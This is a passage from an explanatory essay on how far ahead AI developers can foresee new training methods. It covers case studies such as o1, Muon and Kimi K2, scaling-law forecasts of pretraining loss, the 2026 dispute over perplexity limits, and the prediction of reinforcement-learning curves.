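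The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports that after GPT-5 came out, Tworek, then still at OpenAI, said the company was preparing a much better version of the Olympiad model for release in the coming months. In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 100% on AIME according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2*. That score doesn't show that GPT-5.2 used the Olympiad techniques, because AIME answers are easy to check and the techniques weren't needed for problems of that kind.

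None of these statements links the techniques to a particular released model, so they give only a lower limit for the lead time. Six months passed between the first ideas and the contest. If OpenAI kept to its plan and "several months" means at least three, at least nine months passed between the first ideas and release.

### Muon, from a speed contest to Kimi K2

The optimizer Muon took a similar length of time to reach a frontier-scale model, and most of that history is public. Muon began in a contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. On 4 October 2024, the researcher Keller Jordan used it to cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

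A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. During training, the optimizer receives a gradient, which shows how a small change to each number would affect the loss. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the step for each number separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, M, which mathematicians can split into three parts:

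M = U S Vᵀ

U and V contain the directions in which the matrix could change, and S contains the strength of the gradient in each direction. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 and updates the matrix W with a step of size η:

W ← W − η U Vᵀ

Weak directions therefore get as large a step as strong ones, and the model may learn things that it would learn only slowly with AdamW. Calculating U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates their product with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

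In December 2024 Jordan and colleagues published *Muon*, which describes the method and reports that it also sped up training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model reached the target performance in 10 hours, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. *Muon* lists as an open question whether the method would work for models of more than 20 billion parameters trained on over a trillion tokens.

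In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, published in February 2025, Liu, Su and colleagues at the Chinese lab Moonshot AI report two problems with the original version of Muon. In longer runs, the numbers in the matrices kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them precisely. The researchers fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every number slightly at each step. The second problem was that the size of Muon's steps depended on the shape of the matrix. In a matrix with A rows and B columns, a typical entry of the update UVᵀ is about 1/√max(A, B), so wide or tall matrices changed too little. Multiplying the step by 0.2 × √max(A, B) gave every matrix steps of about the size AdamW would take.

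With these changes, Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW used to reach the same loss, a compute multiplier of about 1.9. Moonshot also trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens and released it. The model has 16 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. A careful reader in February 2025 could reasonably have considered these results conclusive.

But another problem appeared when Moonshot trained a larger model. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a medium-sized run with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token, in which the attention scores grew past 1,000. These scores determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and very large ones can make training unstable or ruin the run. The model calculates them by multiplying queries by keys, two sets of numbers that it produces with two learned matrices.

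Moonshot's fix, called QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention head after every training step. If that score exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies both the query and key matrices by √(100 / largest score). A score of 400 gives a factor of one half, which reduces the product of the queries and keys to a quarter and brings the score back to 100. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. It released the model on 11 July 2025.

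That was nine months after Jordan's record, seven after the write-up and four and a half after Moonshot's paper. Moonshot's own researchers had more than four and a half months' notice, since they must have known how well Moonlight performed before they published the paper.

Muon's success with Moonlight in February did not establish that it would work for Kimi K2 in July. Kimi K2 used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 30 times as many as Moonlight, by the rule of thumb for pretraining and counting only active parameters. The version of Muon that worked for Moonlight might well have failed at that size. Even a conclusive sign holds only up to some scale, so a forecaster needs to know how much larger the planned run will be. Muon is also an improvement rather than a paradigm, so its history is better evidence of how fast a good technique spreads than of how long a paradigm takes to develop.

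### How far to trust these lead times

Putting the cases together shows how few of the milestones have public dates.

| Case | First sign of life | Conclusive sign | Decision to scale | Finished model | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2021 (32 to 44 months) | October or November 2023 (10 to 11 months) | After the conclusive sign; no public date | No public date | 12 September 2024 |
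| GPT-4 | No public date | No public date | No public date | August 2022 (about 7 months) | 14 March 2023 |
| Olympiad model | About January 2025 (at least 9 months) | July 2025 (at least "several months") | About May 2025, for the contest only | Experimental model only | No confirmed date |
| Muon in Kimi K2 | October 2024 (9 months) | February 2025 (4.5 months) | No public date | No public date | 11 July 2025 |

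The figures in brackets are lead times. Those for the Olympiad model depend on OpenAI having kept to its announced plan. Comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them down a column, because "first sign of life" means a few experiments of unknown quality for o1 and a public record for Muon.

The lead times, measured from a conclusive sign or a finished model, range from four and a half to eleven months, as the second premise predicts. But there are only four cases, and three come from one company. Only o1 clearly involves a new training paradigm. The Olympiad techniques might turn out to be another, but it is not yet clear whether they provide a new way to use compute or only extend RL to more tasks.

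Some of the dates also come from memory. Brown gave his date about a year and a half after the event and wasn't sure of the month. Only a very large error would matter, though. If he was off by three months either way, the lead time would still be between about 7 and 14 months.

Hindsight could distort the story more than the date. The people who describe the autumn of 2023 as a turning point know that o1 succeeded, and they work or used to work for the company that gets the credit. Some of them admit they were wrong. Lightman had less conviction than Brown at the start, and their colleague Ilge Akkaya originally believed robotics was the way forward. That makes their account more believable, but a document from 2023 would be much better evidence than an interview from 2025.

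All four cases in the table are successes, so they don't show that a result which excites researchers today will become a product in ten months. Brown says that a lot of the research leading up to o1 didn't pan out, and the table includes none of that work.

The sample could also leave out successful methods that gave little warning, because people give interviews about breakthroughs with a good story behind them. A change that looked minor in every small test but helped a great deal in the final run would probably get no interview, and its lead time would be only a few weeks or months. The late changes to GPT-4.5 that surprised its team suggest that such cases exist.

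### What lengthens or shortens the wait

The final training run probably took up only part of the 10 to 11 months between the conclusive sign and o1-preview. Even if OpenAI's RL run took 12 weeks, three times as long as Beam's, the company must have spent most of the interval preparing the run and turning the result into a product.

Finding the compute takes time because it has to be taken from other projects. Brown told Latent Space that OpenAI had to do this to scale up reasoning in 2023, when it was smaller and had less compute than it does now. A company could move faster if it had plenty of spare GPUs or if its leaders had already decided to invest. Brown believes OpenAI got reasoning models when it did because it recognised the early results and invested heavily.

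Engineering takes time as well. Lightman says researchers who come to OpenAI from universities used to be surprised by how many of its problems are engineering problems. A method that works on a few machines may need new software to run on thousands, and each part of that software can fail in its own way. Brown compares this with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were years apart even though the basic idea of using more data and more GPUs was already clear.

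Testing may become a bigger cause of delay as models think for longer. The Olympiad model worked for hours on its problems. Brown gives the example of a model that thinks for 1,500 hours, so each test takes about two months. Researchers can run many tests at once, but they often need the results of one experiment to choose the next, and three rounds in a row would take half a year. Brown considers this the strongest argument for expecting slower AI progress. Slow tests could also reduce useful warning, because they delay the conclusive sign that a method works as well as the work that follows it.

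Turning a method into a product also takes time. Nair says that the reasoning team grew from about a dozen people to more than 300 as OpenAI added safety work, software tools and preparations for release. Tworek said the Olympiad model was delayed partly because public releases now have to be highly polished. A lab can save time by lowering that standard. OpenAI first released o1 as a preview, and its researchers weren't sure whether people would be disappointed that it wasn't better at everything. They hoped users would pay more attention to where the method was heading than to what this one model could do.

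Safety testing overlaps with product work, so the time it takes can't simply be subtracted from the total. OpenAI's published credits for o1 list 17 people under preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, and separate groups for safety research and for attempts to make the model misbehave. OpenAI also thanks outside testers who had access at early stages of development. More testing may add weeks if a lab starts it after training, but almost no time if the testers can work on earlier versions.

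Competition can greatly shorten the last stage before release, but it has much less effect on the years of research before that. In December 2025, Altman ordered a "code red" push after Google released Gemini 3 in November, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Day After AI. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 later in December. A few weeks are too short to discover a method, scale it up and train a frontier model with it, so OpenAI must have done most of that work before the push began.

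Rivals can also catch up in less time than the first lab needed. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, whereas Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic followed within a few months of its release. They knew by then that the method worked. Later models in the same paradigm may also arrive quickly, because a new technique leaves many easy improvements. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, seven months after o1-preview. Insiders are therefore likely to get the longest warning before the first model of a new kind.

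A lab can also choose to delay a training run. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. For methods Anthropic has already decided to use, the delay adds six weeks or more to the lead time. Its researchers can run more small tests in the meantime, so they may start the large run with better evidence than they had in November. A method that becomes ready during the delay could reach the public sooner, because it can be used in this run.

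*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six more weeks of notice about one company's model may therefore give governments hardly any more time before such capabilities exist somewhere.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This lengthens the time between finishing a model and releasing it, and because the release date depends on the filters, nobody can calculate the lead time in advance. The company can still use such a model internally, although as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new one for capabilities research. If the model then speeds up that research, it will affect AI progress before its general release.

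## Predicting a large pretraining run from small ones

The third premise of the argument for early warning is that researchers can learn from small runs how a method will perform at scale. If small runs are a poor guide, months of notice are of little use. Pretraining is the most favourable case because the loss follows a simple formula over a very wide range of compute.

### The power law

The version in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is:

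L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss at the end of training and C is the training compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a lab uses, because the preceding words don't fully determine the next one. The other term, aCᵇ, is the part of the loss that more compute can reduce. The exponent b is a small negative number that sets how fast this part shrinks as compute grows, and a is the size of this part at one unit of compute.

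Under this formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the reducible loss. Suppose a lab trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and gets losses of 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14 (the numbers are invented). The loss fell by 0.20 and then by 0.16, so the second drop was 80% of the first. A floor of c = 1.50 fits this pattern, since the three losses are then 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 above it. That gives a = 1 and b = log₁₀ 0.8, or about −0.097. For a run of 100,000 units, 1,000 times larger than the largest test, the reducible loss shrinks by a fifth three more times:

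L = 1.50 + 0.64 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.83

Small measurement errors can distort the prediction. If the lab had measured 2.15 in the third run instead of 2.14, the best-fitting floor would be 1.70 and the prediction 1.89. The original curve reaches 1.89 with a sixth of the compute. Real labs fit the formula to many more than three runs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The formula also assumes that the lab divides its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wrongly concluded from small runs that the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of text. A DeepMind team found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Labs that followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little text, as Lourie and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Later work traced the disagreement to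 details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained in the same way as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It used the fit to predict GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from that run.

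OpenAI also tried to predict a skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The researchers found that the average over a group of problems roughly followed another power law:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

Here α and k are positive constants. A problem the model solves once in 100 attempts counts as 4.6 in the average, and one it always solves counts as zero. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions, based on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, were very accurate on the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate on most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

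A pass rate close to zero is very hard to measure, so OpenAI had to leave out problems that some of the small models never solved, even with many attempts. If an ability is missing from every small model, researchers have nothing to extrapolate, so the method can't give early warning of it.

On other tasks, the trend reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI reports no forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

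The loss forecast is good evidence for the third premise, but it was made under easy conditions, because GPT-4 scaled up a recipe that OpenAI already knew well. OpenAI also chose which predictions to publish, so its report can't show how often such forecasts fail.

### How well small runs rank the options

A derisking experiment often only has to show which of two options will be better in the large run, which is easier than forecasting a number.

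Magnusson's team tested how often this works for choosing training text. They assembled 25 collections of text and trained models on each, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random starting points, for 1,050 models in total. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that did better with small models also did better at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on ten sets of multiple-choice questions.

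Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, using roughly 2% of the compute of the largest models. Many of the mistakes were probably in close contests, where the wrong choice made little difference.

The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling curves across several model sizes, and none did better than the simple ranking for the same compute. That is surprising, because a curve can be used to predict a crossover, unlike a ranking at one size. The trends seemed to cross often, but the team found it hard to tell real crossovers from chance. With some collections, scores at the largest size had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points between runs that differed only in random starting point and text order.

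The largest models in this study were tiny by frontier standards, and the extrapolation covered a factor of about 45 in compute, compared with 10,000 for the prediction of GPT-4's loss. A better test would be very expensive. DataDecide took about 820,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as Hugging Face used for the whole SmolLM3 project, and a frontier version would require a lab to train 25 full-size models when it needs only one.

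Some wrong predictions from small runs may be due to poor tuning. Before training, researchers choose hyperparameters, settings such as the optimizer's step size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no power law. It was visible but imprecise with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

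Larger models were less sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within a small margin of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A good new method can therefore look bad in a small test because the team ran it with settings that suit the old one. Tuning the settings for the new method takes little compute, since 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters use about as much as one run at a billion.

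Even after all this tuning, the curves were reliable only for models up to about ten times larger. Beyond that, the forecast depends increasingly on the floor c, and estimates of c varied widely between separate samples of runs. OpenAI's success with GPT-4 doesn't contradict this, because its small runs were probably much larger than these and it published one good forecast rather than a success rate.

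### Reading a compute multiplier off two curves

If a lab draws scaling curves for its old recipe and for a new one, with compute along the bottom, the horizontal gap between them gives the compute multiplier:

multiplier = C_old / C_new

The multiplier compares how much compute the old and new recipes need to reach the same loss. In the invented example, the old recipe reaches a loss of 2.14 with 100 units of compute. If the new one reaches that loss with 50, its multiplier is 2.

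The same example shows roughly how easily a lab could detect multipliers of the sizes in Amodei's January 2025 essay. At 100 units of compute, a typical multiplier of 1.2 lowers the loss by about 0.01, which is no more than the measurement error that spoiled the forecast above. A multiplier of 2 lowers it by 0.04, and a multiplier of 10 by 0.13. Labs may need many careful runs to confirm a typical improvement, but a very large one should be noticeable early.

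A multiplier stays the same at every size only if the new curve is the old one shifted sideways, with the same floor and the same exponent. If the floors are equal but the exponents are b for the old recipe and b′ for the new one, the multiplier changes with the new recipe's compute in proportion to

C^(b′/b − 1)

Suppose the multiplier is 2 in small runs, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by 19% with the new recipe and 20% with the old. The multiplier falls to about 1.4 at 1,000 times the compute and to 1 at about 250,000 times, the crossover above which the new recipe is worse. To predict this, a team that tested both recipes over only a tenfold range would have to detect the difference between 19% and 20%.

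Exponents can differ for ordinary reasons. A change might help a small model learn simple patterns that a larger model would have learned anyway, so its benefit fades with scale. Or it might fix a problem that occurs only in large models, so a small test shows no benefit.

Uncertainty about the floor causes a similar problem. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the model's numbers within a steady range. Post-norm, the original design, puts them after each main step of the calculation, and pre-norm puts them before. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the curves crossed and put post-norm ahead at some larger size. When they assumed a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They couldn't tell from the runs which assumption was right, so they chose pre-norm, partly because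 it was ahead where they had data and was much easier to tune. Today's labs also use pre-norm, but the field took nearly three years to settle on it.

### Why predictable loss leaves abilities uncertain

A lab could forecast the loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability.

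Smooth progress on individual steps can produce a jump in success on long tasks. If a task requires getting 20 independent steps right, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step, the completion rate is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Someone who had seen only the weakest model might reasonably have thought the task was out of reach.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces another difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose training raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%. The model now gets the question right if the most likely wrong answer has stayed at 25%, but still gets it wrong if that answer has risen to 35%. A forecast based only on the right answer's probability can't distinguish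 these cases.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring the probability their small models assign to the correct answer. With this measure, Magnusson's team predicted which training text would give better scores on two programming tests that were otherwise too hard for the small models. The accuracy of these predictions rose from near chance to 80%. The same change didn't help with two maths tests.

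In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to predict. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of those followed a different pattern there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and then fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices.

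The 39% figure comes from one set of fairly small models, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of forecasting a frontier model's abilities. Some tasks may have looked trendless because the models were too weak or too alike. An average over many tasks is also likely to be steadier than the result on any one of them. Still, the figure shows that a good forecast for one task, such as OpenAI's for HumanEval, is weak evidence that a lab could forecast another.

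Loss is much more useful for comparing two designs trained on the same text. When the text is the same, models with equal loss have about equal abilities, even if their designs differ. Lourie and colleagues found this for pre-norm and post-norm models on several simple tests. A lab can therefore have good reason to think one design will beat another without knowing what the better model will be able to do.

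Changing the training text breaks this link. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

### The dispute over perplexity

The gap between loss and ability became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss to decide when AI development should pause. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss:

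perplexity = eᴸ

A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. He proposed shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that labs would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

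Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Probably few people have better access to OpenAI's test results than he does, so his uncertainty is strong evidence that insiders can predict that a model will be more capable without knowing what it will be able to do.

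OpenAI also published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An outsider who had extended the earlier trend by date would have badly underestimated the 2026 models. Staff who knew the new recipe and the planned size of the run could have predicted the loss much more accurately, because a scaling curve relates loss to compute rather than to date.

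Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He agrees that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but his main objection is that the forecast leaves out RL. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

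| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so better pretraining helped. But o1 and o3 scored higher still with the same loss as GPT-4o, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed both stronger models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

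Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the size of this effect for models whose parameters anyone can download. He predicted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their pretraining loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that progress (35% to 75%, allowing for statistical error) would have happened without any improvement in loss. The release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, so the estimate doesn't isolate RL, and Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to the leading closed labs.

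The share may have been larger at OpenAI for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart. Except for GPT-4.5, he attributes nearly all of the company's progress in between to reasoning and other later training. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period, which makes the comparison less exact.

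Token splitting is a bigger problem for comparisons between companies. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-token text is 900, its loss per token is 0.90. Splitting the same text into 1,300 tokens lowers that to 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's range, though the model is no better at predicting the text. Davidmanheim warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the number of characters, fixes the problem, and Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind.

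Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less about the facts than about how to respond to them. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal. Larsen and his co-authors still support a limit, but they think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

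The established curve can fail as an early warning because a new paradigm may improve something it doesn't measure. The pretraining curve was the best forecasting tool OpenAI had in 2023, but on its own it gave no reason to expect o1. The researchers who did expect o1 were looking at scores on maths tests and reading what the model wrote. To predict how far the method would go, they needed a new curve with RL compute on the horizontal axis, but they had few points to draw it from and no guarantee that it would be a power law.

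## Predicting reinforcement learning from the early part of a run

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it published a chart of maths scores rising with RL compute but gave no formula for extending the curve. The first large public study of how to extend such a curve came 13 months later. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to train models with RL, mostly at Meta, and checked whether the early part of a run predicted the rest.

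Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 maths problems with checkable answers. The researchers kept 1,000 of these problems out of training and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates. Its pass rate is the share of correct attempts. A single RL run therefore gives a whole curve of pass rates, whereas a pretraining curve usually needs a separate run for each point.

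### An S-shaped curve

The formula they fitted is:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, because the denominator is then 2. The exponent B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, a run of ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the eventual gain, and with B = 2 it achieves 99%. C_mid and B affect only how fast the pass rate approaches the ceiling, not the ceiling itself.

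On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve looks like a stretched S. The pass rate rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens out. The researchers usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because early scores often didn't follow the curve.

They also tried a power law, which works for pretraining loss. When they fitted it to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solved every problem every time. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 in both cases, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The two formulas become almost identical late in a run, so a power law can find the right ceiling if the researchers fit it only to late data, but by then they have already used most of the compute that the forecast was supposed to save.

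### Three sizes of test

Khatri and colleagues ran their tests in stages, much as Hugging Face did for pretraining. They first tested individual changes for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. They couldn't run these tests much longer because the starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 hours. They then combined the best changes into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran leave-one-out tests of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Finally, they trained one model with ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours.

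In the first stage, some changes raised the ceiling a lot. One was a different loss function, the formula that turns scored attempts into updates. Another was using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This helped because the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Several other popular changes, such as different ways of rescaling the scores or averaging over attempts, mainly affected speed.

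In the leave-one-out tests, however, removing any one component from ScaleRL left the ceiling about the same, within an error margin of 0.02, and mostly made training slower. Even the precision fix hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model once the other changes were in place, though it helped again on a larger one. A team that had tested the fix only on the old recipe would have misjudged how much it would add to the new one.

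Three bigger changes did raise the ceiling of the finished recipe:

| Setup | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Same, with room for longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Same, with a larger batch of attempts per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| ScaleRL, larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

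Longer answers and larger batches each made the model take more than four times as long to get halfway, so either change would have looked like a mistake in a short test.

### How a slower method overtakes a faster one

In an invented example of such a crossover, two methods start from the same model, with R₀ = 0.30 and B = 1. Method X has a ceiling of 0.55 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 0.65 and a C_mid of 3,000 GPU-hours.

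| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.425 | 0.388 |
| 4,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.548 | 0.640 |

A lab that stopped both tests at 1,000 GPU-hours and picked the higher score would choose X and end up with the worse model. If it fitted a curve to each run, it might see that X's gains were already slowing while most of Y's were still to come. Khatri and colleagues recommend choosing methods by their ceilings first and their speed second, at least for long training runs.

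In real runs the crossover can come very late. If the model in the table of real setups starts with a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted parameters imply that the setting with longer answers scores higher only after 28,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours. Comparing scores even after 16,000 GPU-hours would have ranked the two settings wrongly.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the number of attempts a model makes at each problem before an update, using about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models. They found crossovers, where the setting that leads early in a run later falls behind. With 8 attempts per problem, the model updates often and improves quickly but soon levels off, while with more attempts it improves slowly at first but eventually performs better.

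On problems that the starting model already solved 30 to 60% of the time, the best number of attempts rose steadily with compute, up to 512. On problems that it almost never solved, the best number was smaller and the trend was less regular. The trend also varied with the model and the set of problems, so a lab that changes either one may have to repeat its tests.

### How far ahead the forecasts reached

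The ScaleRL study used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run to predict scores over the remaining 50,000. It also used the first 16,000 hours of training on Llama 4 Scout to predict the result at 45,000. Actual scores stayed close to the predicted curve in both runs. The leave-one-out forecasts, from 8,000 hours to 16,000, were also accurate.

These forecasts extend the curves by a factor of two or three, compared with 10,000 for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. They were also easier than the GPU-hours suggest, because the researchers had already seen most of the rise. According to the fitted curve, the longest run had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. For Scout, the figures are 90% and 98%. If the 8-billion-parameter model started at a pass rate of 0.3, guessing that its score wouldn't change after 50,000 hours would have been wrong by less than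 0.02. The curve was more accurate than that guess, and much more accurate than the power law.

A forecast from early in the rise is harder because methods with very different ceilings can have nearly the same early scores. A hypothetical method Z also starts at 0.30 with B = 1 but has a ceiling of 1.00 and a C_mid of 6,000. After 300 GPU-hours, Y scores 0.332 and Z scores 0.333, a difference far too small to measure reliably. At 100,000 GPU-hours, Y scores 0.64 and Z scores 0.96. When compute is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is roughly (A − R₀) × C / C_mid, so doubling both A − R₀ and C_mid leaves the early gain almost unchanged.

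The formula also can't predict a breakdown. When the researchers trained a model with a recipe based on DeepSeek's, it became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. The best warning sign was the share of attempts cut off by the length limit. When that share reached 10 to 15%, performance usually fell and didn't recover by itself. A team that watches only the pass rate might miss this sign.

All of these runs used variants of a known method, mostly on maths, and the 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Good forecasts here are useful for choosing a recipe but much less informative about a method that nobody has scaled before.

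### A rival formula and a wider range of tasks

Runs that stop before the curve flattens can't show where the ceiling is. For that reason, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, replaced the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis:

R(C) = R_ref + S × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and S is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The line approximates the middle of the S-curve. For method Y, a line with S = 0.20 through the midpoint stays within 0.01 of the curve from 1,000 to 9,000 GPU-hours. At 30,000 hours the line gives 0.68, compared with 0.62 on the curve, and at 300,000 it gives 0.88, compared with 0.65. A lab with data only from the middle could fit both formulas well and be unable to tell which forecast is right.

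Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding tasks. They fitted both formulas, the straight line and the S-curve, to the first 200 training steps, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the maths-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Adding some coding tasks had changed which formula worked better, and the quality of the early fits did not reveal this.

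Forecasts up to twice the compute were reliable for maths and for the average over all tests, but noisier for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also trained a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and on many tasks outside maths its scores moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. A lab can therefore use a smooth maths curve to predict that its model will get better at maths, but not whether it will get better at anything else. This matters for foreseeing a paradigm because a method that improved only maths would be much less important than one that improved reasoning in general.

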